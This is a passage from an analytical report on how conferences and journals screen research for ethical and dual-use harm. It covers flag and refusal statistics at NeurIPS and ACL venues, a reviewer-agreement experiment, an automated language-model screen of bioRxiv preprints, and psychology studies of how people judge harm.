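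*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. Specialists reviewed flagged papers regardless of their chances of acceptance on technical grounds, because the organisers wanted to educate authors more than police them. The program chairs accepted eight papers on conditions that all eight later met. They refused one because they thought its authors could not make the necessary changes before the final version was due, so the refusal reflected the conference timetable as well as the seriousness of the problem. Reviewers also flagged ten papers in a separate datasets and benchmarks track, which joined the process late, and the organisers refused one of these partly for ethical reasons.

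NeurIPS refused four of 13 flagged papers and then one of 265 in 2021, but many of the 265 would have failed on technical grounds anyway. It accepted about 16 per cent of them, or roughly 42. Including the one refusal, about 43 flagged papers were good enough technically, so refusals fell from 4 in 13 to about 1 in 43. Authors may have submitted less troubling work, but the organisers had also decided that ethics reviews should be "educational, not prohibitive".

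Published counts of flagged NeurIPS papers differ for 2022. NeurIPS (2023) gives preliminary figures of 474 flagged papers out of 10,858 in 2022 and 502 out of 13,321 in 2023. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, the chairs of that process, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), counted 500 for 2022, with 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets track. The 2022 figures in NeurIPS (2023) are 362 and 112 for the same tracks. Late flags cannot explain the whole discrepancy, since the later count is lower for the main track but higher for the datasets track.

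Many of the 2022 flags had little basis. Reviewers had ticked no specific concern for 115 of the 419 flagged main-track papers, and a manual check found no apparent problem in 103 of those. In the datasets track, the chairs confirmed problems in 31 of the 81 flagged papers. They rated two as minor, 25 as serious and four as severe enough to recommend refusal or conditional acceptance. The track chairs made the final decisions, which Luccioni and colleagues do not report.

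Reviewers' habits and the design of the form could easily change the flag rate, as could researchers' conduct. The 2023 chairs took the fall in the rate from 4.4 to 3.8 per cent as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. By the same reasoning, researchers had become more careless a year later, when the rate rose to 5.5 per cent, or 958 of 17,491 submissions (NeurIPS, 2024). The form changed in 2023, when main-track reviewers had to name at least one area of concern. The year before, they had named none for 80 papers and ticked "I don't know" for 38. The new requirement alone would raise the count in every named area, so it may explain part of the rise in flags for discrimination and bias from 47 to 122.

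The NeurIPS posts give no main-track refusal counts after 2021. The 2025 fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025) lists 641 ethics reviewers and 21,575 submissions, but neither it nor the program chairs' retrospective reports how many papers were flagged or refused. For 2026, the organisers have so far published the procedure but no results.

In 2023, the program chairs of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) reviewed 190 flagged papers. They handled plagiarism and other policy matters themselves and referred harder ethical questions to a committee, which examined at least 20 papers in detail. Under their guidelines, a paper on a model with potential biases went to the committee only if someone had deployed the model or the harm was immediate, so the committee was less likely to see slower or more speculative harms. The chairs accepted five papers conditionally, and either accepted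 the others after clarification or rejected them on technical merit.

### Conferences on language technology

Language-technology conferences have recorded more of what happens after a paper is flagged. At the 2021 meeting of ACL's North American chapter, NAACL, reviewers flagged 156 of 1,967 submissions across three tracks. The ethics chairs first removed flags with no written justification and a few that were baseless, which left 113 papers for specialists (NAACL, 2021). Most of those were already likely to be rejected on other grounds, so the chairs made recommendations on only 30. They advised accepting 11 unchanged, accepting 15 conditionally and rejecting four.

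The program chairs had the final say and were more lenient than the ethics chairs. *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021) reports seven conditional acceptances, of which six were later accepted in full and one was refused. Some of the four papers that the ethics chairs wanted to refuse were rejected on technical grounds anyway.

Since then ACL's ethics committee has collected figures from many meetings in *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, mainly to help future chairs estimate their workload. Many cells are blank, and some of the listed refusals are only recommendations. The entry for the 2023 conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) lists two refusals, but according to a note beside it, the conference ultimately refused no papers for ethical reasons. The 2021 entry lists 145 conditional acceptances among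 76 reviewed papers, perhaps because someone swapped the two numbers.

The records also omit some refusals. At ACL's main 2021 meeting, an area chair refused a paper for ethical reasons during ordinary review and the ethics chairs let the decision stand, but the meeting's entry shows no ethical refusals. The ethics chair of EACL 2026, the European chapter's meeting, also recorded none but noted that some area chairs may have based their decisions on the ethics reviews.

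ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) tracks papers further than the other records do. Under ACL Rolling Review, authors receive their reviews before deciding whether to commit a paper to a particular conference. Specialists found serious ethical problems in 26 papers and minor ones in 24. Authors committed seven of the 26 papers with serious problems to ACL 2024, and the conference accepted three. They committed 19 of the 24 with minor problems, and the conference accepted 12. The ethics committee wanted to refuse four more papers. Authors committed one of these, and the conference rejected it. Critical ethics reviews may have discouraged authors from committing their papers, but papers with serious ethical problems may also have had worse technical reviews. Authors who didn't commit their papers could revise them for a later conference, so we cannot count those papers as abandoned.

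In the table, a dash marks a figure missing from these records. For ACL conferences other than NAACL, the last two columns may contain recommendations instead of final decisions.

| Venue | Submissions | Flagged | Reviewed by specialists | Conditionally accepted | Refused on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 9,467 | – | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 250 | 8, all later accepted | 1 |
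| NeurIPS 2022 | 10,858 | 474 (4.4%) or 500 (4.6%) | – | – | – |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | – | – | – |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 17,491 | 958 (5.5%) | – | – | – |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | – | – | – | – |
| ICLR 2023 | – | 190 | at least 20 | 5 | none reported |
| NAACL 2021 | 1,967 | 156 (7.9%) | 113 | 7, of which 6 later accepted | at least 1 |
| EMNLP 2020 | – | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| ACL 2021 | – | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
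| EMNLP 2022 | – | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2023 | – | 83 | 83 | 55 | 0 |
| ACL 2024 | – | 391 | 56 | – | 4 recommended |
| EMNLP 2024 | – | 369 | 73 | 47 | – |
| ACL 2025 | – | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | – | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Life-science journals, dual-use review | – | – | – | – | – |
| Springer Nature, papers about human groups | – | – | – | – | – |

### What authors had to change

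Specialists mostly asked authors to write more. At NeurIPS 2021, they often recommended only that authors discuss harmful consequences more fully or describe the work's limitations more frankly. In one conditional acceptance letter, NAACL asked the authors to discuss the real-world effects of deploying their technology, including whom its failures might hurt, whether it worked equally well for marginalized groups, and what malicious uses regulators should know about. Such additions may help a regulator or a careful engineer, but they leave the method as easy to misuse as before.

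Some requests went further, and most of them concerned data. A few authors at NeurIPS 2020 had to remove problematic datasets. In 2021, specialists sometimes recommended new experiments, a different dataset or limits on distributing data and code. Several submissions used datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, such as the image dataset Tiny Images. In the 2022 datasets track, specialists often asked for better documentation of consent, privacy and outside oversight.

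Limits on release came up less often. ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* includes a sample review of a system that could expose people as LGBTQIA, correctly or not. The reviewer sees no way to avoid the harm and concludes that the best the authors can do is promise not to release their model, data and code. If the conference accepted the paper, the published version would still describe the method. The ACL 2024 committee borrowed a practice from software security, recommending that researchers who study attacks on language models warn the companies concerned before publishing.

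Conditional acceptance helps enforce requested changes because someone checks the final version. Most requests had no such check. EMNLP 2022 accepted 15 papers conditionally and another 29 with ethics comments, but nobody checked whether those 29 followed the comments. At NeurIPS 2021, authors replied to only 140 of 452 ethics reviews, though some who did not reply may still have revised their papers. At ACL's 2021 meeting, 110 of the 195 reviewed papers had common problems, for which the chairs used standard written advice.

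Many requests also had little to do with the consequences of publication. Hakkani-Tur and colleagues grouped most of the ethics chairs' recommendations at NAACL under three problems: too little thought about the implications of the research, possible breaches of copyright or websites' terms of service, and possible mistreatment of research participants, such as poor pay for online workers. At ICLR in 2025, the legality of data drew the most flags (38), according to unofficial notes in CSPaper's *ICLR 2025 Townhall* (2025). At NeurIPS 2023, reviewers cited inappropriate applications or impact for 76 of the 395 flagged main-track papers and discrimination or bias for 122. The totals in the table therefore overstate how often conferences screened papers for harm to people outside the study.

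This overlap led to a disagreement at NAACL. The program chairs wanted institutional ethics boards and legal departments to settle questions about participants and copyright, since a board may take months over a protocol and a conference has only a few weeks. The ethics chairs replied that boards decide whether a study should go ahead, while a conference decides whether to publish it, but the program chairs saw these as essentially the same question. The program chairs have a good case on workers' pay, which a board can correct before the work starts. The ethics chairs have the better case on stigma or surveillance, which mostly affect people outside the study. But the program chairs also noticed that some authors would have had to rethink their whole project, and no conference can arrange that in the weeks before publication.

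### Journals

Life-science editors have left a less detailed record. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) found that detailed reviews of papers and restrictions on information, through redaction, export controls or similar means, had been rare, but it gave no figures. It also found that journals had no shared policy, that editors had no systematic way to get advice from government experts, and that nobody was adequately assessing or sharing the lessons of earlier cases.

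*One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey in which David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, and his colleagues contacted 400 randomly chosen life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7 per cent had a written dual-use policy and 5.8 per cent (nine journals) had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. The second figure may be too low, because editors cannot report dual-use papers they do not recognize as such. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual use".

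Refusals seem to be rarer still. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* states that journals hardly ever refuse papers on biosafety or biosecurity grounds, and none of the 127 chief editors in a survey reported doing so. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* reviews well-known disputes over influenza and horsepox papers, all of which ended in a decision to publish. Well-known cases are a biased sample, though, because a paper that an editor quietly refused would be unlikely to attract attention.

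Editors have sometimes sought changes to papers instead of rejecting them. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* reports that they persuaded authors to redact or modify details "on several occasions", but we cannot calculate a rate without knowing how many papers they examined. According to *A New Approach*, editors also asked for more information about safety precautions and often ran an editorial alongside the paper to stress its scientific value.

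At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in September 2025, publishers and editors compared author declarations, expert reviews and procedures for escalating difficult cases. In its overview of the meeting, WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* calls for more consistent assessment and warns that alternative publication routes are a weak point, but the overview includes no counts of decisions.

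No one has published a count of the papers that editors changed, refused or retracted over group harm under Springer Nature's 2022 guidance. A useful count would include the total number of submissions that describe human groups, and would list changes made to prevent harm separately from ordinary corrections. Until someone publishes one, editorial records cannot support either the claim that the guidance has led to widespread censorship or the claim that editors hardly use it.

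### Reading a low refusal rate

If screening worked as a deterrent, we would expect few refusals, because authors who foresaw trouble would fix their papers or not submit them. ACL's reviewing recommendations suggest that a warning in the call for papers may deter simple failings, such as not disclosing how much annotators were paid. But there would also be few refusals if harmful papers were rare or if reviewers failed to notice them.

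Reviewers missed some papers that raised ethical concerns. In 2021 and 2022 the NeurIPS organisers searched submissions for keywords and found unflagged papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices. They also found papers in 2021 that used withdrawn datasets. They did not publish how many papers they found. In 2021, 97 per cent of flagged papers had a flag from only one reviewer, so whether a paper reached the ethics specialists depended heavily on who read it.

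Reviewers also raised many false alarms. Two specialists reviewed some of the papers, and in about 35 per cent of these neither found an ethical issue, according to figures from Bengio and colleagues. A count of flags therefore includes harmless papers and omits troubling ones, and we do not know which error is larger.

Screening may have affected authors more than the single refusal on ethical grounds suggests. Authors withdrew 29 per cent of flagged papers from NeurIPS 2021, compared with 20 per cent of all submissions. That is about 24 more withdrawals among the 265 flagged papers than the overall rate would predict. The conference accepted only 16 per cent of flagged papers, compared with 25.6 per cent overall. Withdrawals explain only part of this gap, because among papers that were not withdrawn, the acceptance rate was still about 23 per cent for flagged papers and 32 per cent overall.

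The difference cannot all be attributed to the flags. Some reviewers flagged papers because they disliked them, for example because the results were poorly presented, and others used the flag to report plagiarism. Such papers would have done badly even without an ethics review. A better test would compare flagged and unflagged papers with the same initial technical scores. Papers that both specialists cleared would be even more informative. If those still did worse than their scores predicted, the flag itself would be the likely cause. NeurIPS has the data for this comparison but did not include it in its retrospective.

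### Whether to publish the decisions

In a commentary in *Health Security*, Resnik argues that journals should be transparent about how they review dual-use research of concern. He considers transparency important for public trust and accountability, and notes that it is central to Executive Order 14292 and a new National Institutes of Health policy on institutional biosafety committees. In his view, many commentators and officials now recognise that earlier federal policies did not go far enough.

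Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether editors apply their rules fairly. The *Computational Complexity* post observed that outsiders could not tell what criteria NeurIPS had used to refuse four papers in 2020. The papers might have violated professional ethics, or someone might have disliked their questions or results. In biology, *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* proposes that more journals invite experts from several disciplines to assess dual-use papers and publish their comments with the article, as some publishers already do. Readers could then see how editors justify publication, but would learn nothing about the papers they refuse.

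NeurIPS has a similar gap, because authors can make ethics reviews public only for accepted papers. The organisers keep the rest confidential to reduce the exposure of those involved. Luccioni and colleagues saw an educational benefit in publishing reviews but worried about unhelpful public involvement during the process. The many false alarms strengthen the case for confidentiality, since a public flag would cast suspicion on authors whom the specialists later cleared.

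Reviewers may need protection too. ACL warns in its recommendations that reviewers' employers or governments may put pressure on them, and suggests assigning papers to reviewers from other countries, as NAACL did in 2021. In the life sciences, explaining a refusal could also draw attention to dangerous information.

Most of these objections apply to individual papers and are much weaker against annual totals. ACL already asks its ethics chairs to record how many papers reviewers flagged, how many received a specialist review, and how many the conference accepted conditionally or refused. The chairs are also asked to separate refusals on ethical grounds alone from those that also had scientific reasons. Journals could publish the same figures without naming a paper. If a journal refused only one paper in a year, colleagues might guess whose it was, but a publisher could combine figures from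 several years or journals. Totals would not reveal the criteria, so editors would also need to describe the type of harm and the change they requested. For some pathogen papers, even that description would have to be vague.

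## Tests and experiments on how people judge harm

We can test how well reviewers choose which papers to flag by showing the same paper to different people, or by showing people papers that differ in only one respect. We learn little about this from counting flags. NeurIPS gave hundreds of papers to two separate committees in 2021, and psychologists have run experiments on how ethics boards and the public respond to sensitive research.

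### One paper, two committees

In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe an experiment they ran as program chairs of NeurIPS 2021, mainly to measure how much luck affects acceptance. They copied a random 10 per cent of submissions, recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for each, and randomly split those reviewers between the two copies without telling them about the experiment. When authors received their first reviews, 882 of the copied papers were still under consideration.

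One set of committees flagged 23 of these papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22. Only three papers were on both lists.

| | Second committee flagged | Second committee did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee did not flag | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

If the committees had flagged papers at random, their selections would have overlapped by about 0.6 papers on average (23 × 22 / 882), and by three or more only about 2 per cent of the time. So reviewers were probably responding to something in the papers, but not very consistently. When one committee flagged a paper, the other also flagged it only about 13 per cent of the time. That estimate is based on just three papers, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 5 and 32 per cent.

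The committees agreed on 843 of the 882 papers, or 95.6 per cent, but this sounds better than it is. Most papers get no flag, so two committees flagging at random would have agreed on 95.0 per cent. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The chance-corrected agreement score equals 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. Here it is (0.9558 − 0.9503) / (1 − 0.9503), or about 0.11.

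Acceptance decisions were more consistent, but still not very reliable. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of the papers (23 per cent), whereas random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on 35 per cent. This gives a kappa of roughly 0.35. Each committee accepted about half the papers that the other accepted.

The low agreement on flags may have more to do with how rare flags are than with ethics. The committees also had to pick the few best papers for talks and other special billing. One chose 29 and the other 25, and again they agreed on only three. Reviewers seem to find it hard to single out a small number of unusual papers for any purpose.

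Reviewers on the same committee rarely flagged the same paper either. A second reviewer may have seen no need to repeat a colleague's flag, but this cannot explain the results for the duplicate papers, because their committees worked separately.

The two sets of committees flagged almost the same share of papers, about 2.5 per cent, but disagreed about which ones. So even if the flag rate stays steady from year to year, whether an individual author's paper is flagged may depend largely on luck. If NeurIPS had sent specialists every paper that either committee flagged, the specialists would have received 42 papers instead of 22 or 23, and would still have missed any paper that both committees overlooked.

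### Agreement among specialists

Two specialists reviewed 202 of the papers flagged in 2021. Bengio and colleagues report that at least one specialist ticked "no ethical issue" for 61 per cent of these papers, and that the other disagreed in 42 per cent of those cases. The two therefore disagreed on about 52 papers, or 26 per cent of the total (0.61 × 0.42). Both saw an issue in about 79 papers, and neither did in about 71. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.49 if we assume that both specialists were equally likely to find an issue.

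This is much better than 0.11, but the two tasks were different. The specialists judged papers that somebody had already picked out, and a typical specialist saw a problem in about half of them. The committees had to find a handful of papers among hundreds. The specialists also joined the discussion of each paper, so one may have read the other's opinion before deciding. NeurIPS was therefore less consistent in choosing which papers to send to specialists than the specialists were in judging the ones they received, but this doesn't show that specialists would have chosen more consistently from the full pile.

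Specialists seem to have disagreed more often about whether authors had dealt with a problem. For 82 per cent of the papers, at least one specialist indicated that the authors had not acknowledged the problem. In 43 per cent of those cases, the other specialist thought they had acknowledged it adequately, so the two disagreed on about 35 per cent of all papers.

But some of this disagreement may come from the form the specialists filled in. Neither specialist saw an issue in about 35 per cent of papers, and at least one ticked "not acknowledged" for 82 per cent. These shares add up to 117 per cent, so in at least 17 per cent of papers neither specialist saw an issue but at least one recorded that the authors had not acknowledged it. Perhaps they ticked the box because there was nothing to acknowledge.

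Specialists often had to read the whole paper to judge whether the authors had thought about its consequences, and they had little time to do it. The organisers had hoped that specialists could use the authors' checklist answers to find the relevant passages instead.

### False alarms and missed papers

Some false alarms had simple causes. In 2021 the organisers mistakenly listed plagiarism as an example of an ethics issue, and reviewers flagged 47 papers for research integrity, nearly as many as for privacy and security. In 2022, according to Luccioni and colleagues, reviewers had no way to record why they had flagged a paper, so specialists sometimes could not tell what the concern was. A compulsory comment box would take little effort and might discourage careless flags.

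Papers that reviewers missed are harder to learn about. Unlike human reviewers, the keyword searches at NeurIPS treated every submission alike. They worked best for withdrawn datasets, because a search only has to find the dataset's name. They are less suitable for surveillance or face generation, because a search cannot distinguish papers that criticise the technology from papers that improve it, and may miss a harmful method with an unfamiliar name. In 2021 the chairs ran these searches late in the process and recommended that their successors run them early and systematically.

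The 882 duplicate papers allow a rough estimate of how many problems reviewers missed. Suppose about 65 per cent of flags were justified, which is the share of twice-reviewed papers in which at least one specialist saw an issue. Each committee then found about 15 troubling papers. If these included all three papers that both committees flagged, each committee found one in five of the troubling papers the other found. If each also found one in five of all the troubling papers, there were about 75 in total, and each committee missed about 60.

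Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by checking how many animals from a first catch turn up in a second. The estimate here is very uncertain, since one more paper flagged by both committees would reduce the total to about 56 and one fewer would raise it to about 112. It could also be too low, because both committees will tend to find the problems that are easiest to spot. The total would include problems with consent or copyright as well as harm to outsiders. A conference could get a much better figure by asking specialists to read a random sample of unflagged papers.

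### An automated screen of biology preprints

Software can screen far more papers than any committee can, including preprints that no journal editor has seen. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) screened 52,713 preprints posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, using only titles and abstracts. A keyword search for dangerous pathogens, toxins, laboratory techniques and policy terms found 2,361 preprints, or 4.5 per cent, and the researchers assessed the 1,000 most recent more closely.

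OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 then scored each abstract from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine covered dual-use research of concern, three covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and five covered sensitive technical details, such as how to produce or modify a dangerous agent. The model scored each abstract three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The researchers flagged the 232 papers that averaged 3 or higher on at least one criterion. Of these, 114 reached the threshold on a dual-use criterion, 142 on a pandemic criterion and 53 on a technical-detail criterion, with some overlap.

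An abstract could score a 3 without reporting anything dangerous. The model was instructed to count "contextual" evidence, so the use of ferrets, a standard animal for studying how influenza spreads, could suggest airborne transmission even if the authors never mentioned it. One flagged paper, published in *PLoS Pathogens* in 2026, studied how a bat coronavirus infects human cells, work that could help scientists anticipate the next pandemic.

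The researchers checked whether the model gave the same paper similar scores each time. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across the 17 criteria. By the researchers' count, eight criteria met the lower standard and none met the higher one, though the best came very close. Agreement was worst on ways to synthesise or acquire a dangerous agent, one of the things a biosecurity reviewer would most want to know.

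A model can score papers consistently and still be wrong. The researchers gave the same task to a second model, gpt-oss-120b, which gave the keyword-selected papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. Both models were reasonably consistent on several criteria, but a journal using a threshold of 3 could get very different lists from each. The paper also gives several criteria different names in its definitions and its reliability results, so it is unclear which concepts GPT-4.1 scored most consistently.

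As a control, the models scored 500 bioRxiv papers that lacked the keywords and 500 papers from a server used mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science. Average scores were close to zero. This shows that the method can tell pathogen research from other research, but not that it can tell a hazardous pathogen paper from a harmless one, which is the distinction an editor needs. Testing that would require biosecurity experts to assess a large sample without seeing the models' scores, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they had no large-scale human check. They suggest that institutional biosafety committees use such tools to decide which submissions experts should read first, which requires less accuracy than deciding what to publish.

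GPT-4.1 was much weaker than the best models when the paper appeared, so a newer model might score more consistently. But it would still lack the full text, where authors put the methods that matter most for misuse.

### Why rare hazards are hard to screen for

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when hazardous papers are rare. Suppose a conference receives 20,000 papers, slightly fewer than NeurIPS did in 2025, and 20 of them are hazardous. A screen that catches 90 per cent of hazardous papers will find 18. If it also wrongly flags 3 per cent of the 19,980 harmless papers, it will add about 599 false alarms. Specialists will then have to read 617 flagged papers to find the 18 hazardous ones, or about 34 for each.

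The same screen does much better when the problem is common:

| Papers with the problem, out of 20,000 | Found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 599 | 3% |
| 200 | 180 | 594 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 570 | 61% |

A conference's success in using a screen to find common problems, such as poor documentation of consent, is not evidence that the screen will work on rare ones. The same screen could be nearly useless as the only test for papers that could help someone cause a disaster.

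In the case with 20 hazardous papers, a second assessment helps a great deal. If specialists correctly uphold 90 per cent of the justified flags and wrongly uphold 10 per cent of the others, about 76 papers remain, which is a manageable number for program chairs to discuss. Of these, 16 are hazardous and 60 are harmless. Each stage has also missed two hazardous papers. Refusing every paper on the list would wrongly reject nearly four harmless papers for each hazardous one it stopped.

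Reducing the false-alarm rate from 3 to 0.3 per cent would save specialists from reading about 540 papers, while raising the detection rate from 90 to 100 per cent would find only two more hazardous ones. Overworked conference organizers may prefer fewer false alarms. But if those two papers concerned a pathogen that could start a pandemic, finding them could matter more than saving the reading time.

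Nobody knows how common hazardous papers are on bioRxiv. If the 1,000 scored papers were typical of the 2,361 that the keyword search found, the full screen would have flagged about 550. If one in a thousand bioRxiv preprints were truly hazardous, there would be about 53, so about nine in ten flags would be wrong even if the screen caught all 53.

### Do standards shift as problems become rarer?

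The calculation assumes that a reviewer's standards stay the same however many bad papers there are. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that they may not. The researchers asked 84 Harvard students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. They had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical ones. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give participants a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching.

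The share of unethical proposals stayed at a third for half the students and fell gradually from a third to about 4 per cent for the rest. As unethical proposals became rare, the second group became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals of a kind they had approved earlier. The first group showed no such shift. In a related experiment, people judged whether coloured dots were blue, and their judgments shifted in the same way even when the researchers told them to be consistent and offered them money for it.

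If conference reviewers behave the same way, authors could learn to avoid the worst problems while the number of flagged papers stays the same. This is another reason not to treat flag rates as a measure of authors' conduct.

The students had no training, written criteria or colleagues to consult, and the average proposal was 25 words long. They also judged risks to participants, not the consequences of publication. In *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed*, Honeycutt and Weiss use the experiment to help explain why ethics boards object to more and more research, but they concede that the students were not trained reviewers.

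Other studies have found the opposite tendency. In Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe's *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), people judged whether images of white blood cells showed blast cells, which can be a sign of leukaemia. When blast cells became rarer and people were told after each answer whether they were right, they grew more reluctant to identify a cell as a blast. Such reluctance leads people to miss more of the rare cases. Medical professionals showed the same shift, but to a lesser extent. Without feedback, there was little or no shift.

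Lyu and colleagues consider this tendency to miss rare things more consistent across studies than the one Levari found. Levari's effect is strongest when people get no feedback, do not know how rare the target is and have no clear standard for recognising it. Editors meet two of these conditions, because they seldom learn whether a paper caused harm and the standards are vague. But most know that dangerous papers are rare, and knowing that something is rare tends to make people miss it. We therefore cannot predict from these experiments whether editors will become too strict or too lax. A journal could check by slipping old manuscripts in among new ones every year or two and comparing the new verdicts with the original ones.

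### Ethics boards and sensitive topics

In 1985, the psychologist Stephen Ceci and his colleagues Peters and Plotkin sent university ethics boards research proposals that differed in political sensitivity. According to *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, boards were more likely to reject a study of discrimination against white men than an otherwise identical study of discrimination against women and minorities. The boards gave reasons that sounded scientific, such as a small sample, but did not apply them equally to both versions.

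The experiment's main strength is that it matches proposals that have the same methods but different topics. If a board rejects a single controversial study, nobody can be sure whether it objected to the methods or the topic. The topic is the likely reason when boards on average reject one version of a study more often than another.

Boards also disagreed even when they received the same version of a proposal. Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues (1993), in *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards*, note that in the same experiment, one university often approved a proposal unchanged while another in the same city amended or refused it. Comparing topics therefore requires many boards, because with only a few, a difference between boards could be mistaken for a difference between topics.

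Ceci co-wrote both of these later accounts, so they are not independent assessments. Even Honeycutt and Weiss, strong critics of ethics boards who have every reason to welcome the result, call the evidence "tentative". The evidence is also more than forty years old, and political attitudes at universities have changed since.

The boards in the experiment were supposed to protect participants, so the political implications of a finding should not have affected their decisions. But Springer Nature asks editors to consider how a finding might affect a group. An editor could therefore treat two matched papers differently without breaking the publisher's rules, for instance because one group is more vulnerable to discrimination. It would still be wrong for the editor to tell an author that the sample was too small if they would have accepted the same sample in the other paper.

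Rosnow and colleagues also report that boards were fairly good at protecting privacy and overseeing consent but less effective at weighing risks against benefits. This is discouraging for harm-screening, which consists largely of such weighing. A board's decisions may also depend on who sits on it. In a 1991 study they describe, psychologists judged the costs and benefits of hypothetical research. Those who emphasised costs were mostly women with recent doctorates in fields such as counselling who worked in service jobs, while those who emphasised benefits were mostly men with older doctorates in basic psychology who worked in research.

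The study suggests that organisers can affect verdicts by choosing whom to recruit, though it did not show which group judged better. At NeurIPS 2021, 92 of the 105 specialists had expertise in discrimination, bias or fairness and only 13 in legal compliance, although reviewers flagged similar numbers of papers in the two areas (34 and 28). An algorithm matched specialists to papers by expertise, but it could not make up for a shortage of lawyers.

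People may also mistake a dislike of a study's subject or conclusions for a scientific objection. In an experiment with about 100 participants, *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science* compared ratings of morally offensive and neutral studies. Participants rated the offensive studies as less plausible, less convincing and less well conducted, and were less willing to see them funded. The differences were fairly small, between 0.22 and 0.38 standard deviations. If reviewers react the same way, a journal cannot fully separate its check for harm from its check for correctness, and some papers that editors reject for weak methods may have received worse reviews because of their subject. Journals could ask reviewers to assess the methods before they see the results, but that would not help when the topic itself offends them.

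Lemmon and Smith (2026), in *Perceived Risk and Review Decisions for Politically Sensitive Research Protocols*, describe a plan to show participants matched proposals for educational research that differ only in how sensitive the topic is. They also plan to submit the proposals to ethics boards in Texas. They expect the sensitive versions to meet more resistance, but the abstract they presented in May 2026 contains no results.

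### Predicting how the public will react

Editors who reject a paper because it might harm a group have to guess how readers will respond to it. In *Harm Hypervigilance in Public Reactions to Scientific Evidence*, Clark, Graso and colleagues (2023) tested how well people make such guesses. They ran two preregistered studies with a total of 1,865 American adults, in samples meant to be nationally representative.

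In the first study that the Association for Psychological Science (APS) describes in *Public May Overestimate Pushback Against Controversial Research Findings*, 983 people read excerpts from real papers and an invented finding about political intolerance. One real paper reported that female protégés benefit more from male mentors than from female ones. Another reported that children with same-sex parents do as well as other children. A third of participants indicated which of ten responses they would support, such as funding more research, investing in mentoring programmes, or discouraging young women from approaching female mentors. The rest estimated what percentage of American adults would support each response.

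Participants overestimated support for harmful responses and underestimated support for helpful ones. Clark and colleagues describe the overestimates as medium to large on average. People who overestimated harm more were also more likely to favour censoring research. The second study had 882 participants and used three findings. The researchers offered money for accurate estimates and promised to donate $100 to each cause that a majority supported. The results were much the same.

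Journals that refuse papers because of how the public might react should take these findings seriously, but with caution, because the participants were members of the public, not editors. Editors might be better at predicting reactions, or they might be worse because they hear mostly from people who complain. Clark told APS that she would like to study editors and reviewers next.

Some people may also have hidden their support for harmful responses, which would make accurate predictions look too pessimistic. The promised donations were meant to encourage honesty, but one person's answer would rarely change what the majority supported, so people had little to lose by giving the respectable answer.

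The pattern could also arise without any special sensitivity to harm, because people who are unsure of a percentage often guess closer to the middle. Participants correctly predicted that helpful responses had more support than harmful ones, so guesses that leaned towards the middle would tend to be too low for helpful responses and too high for harmful ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to include harmful responses that most people support and helpful ones that few do.

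Average opinion may be the wrong thing for editors to predict. A paper can harm a minority if 2 per cent of readers use it to justify harassment, or if one legislator cites it in support of a discriminatory law, even when nearly everyone else responds well. The experiment is more relevant to fears that a finding will turn the general public against a group. It gives editors reason to ask for evidence of such an effect before they refuse a sound paper.

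## What authors write when asked about harm

Conferences usually ask authors about harm first, and many of the answers are published, either in the paper or in a separate file. Researchers have read or counted several thousand of them. A detailed answer suggests that someone thought about the question. A short or empty one is harder to interpret, because the author may have been evasive or rushed, or may have proved a theorem with no particular harm to report.

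### The compulsory statements of 2020

When NeurIPS made impact statements compulsory in 2020, it asked for both positive and negative consequences and did not count the statement towards the page limit. Authors whose work was very theoretical or general could say that the question did not apply, and the guidance supplied a sentence they could use: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence."

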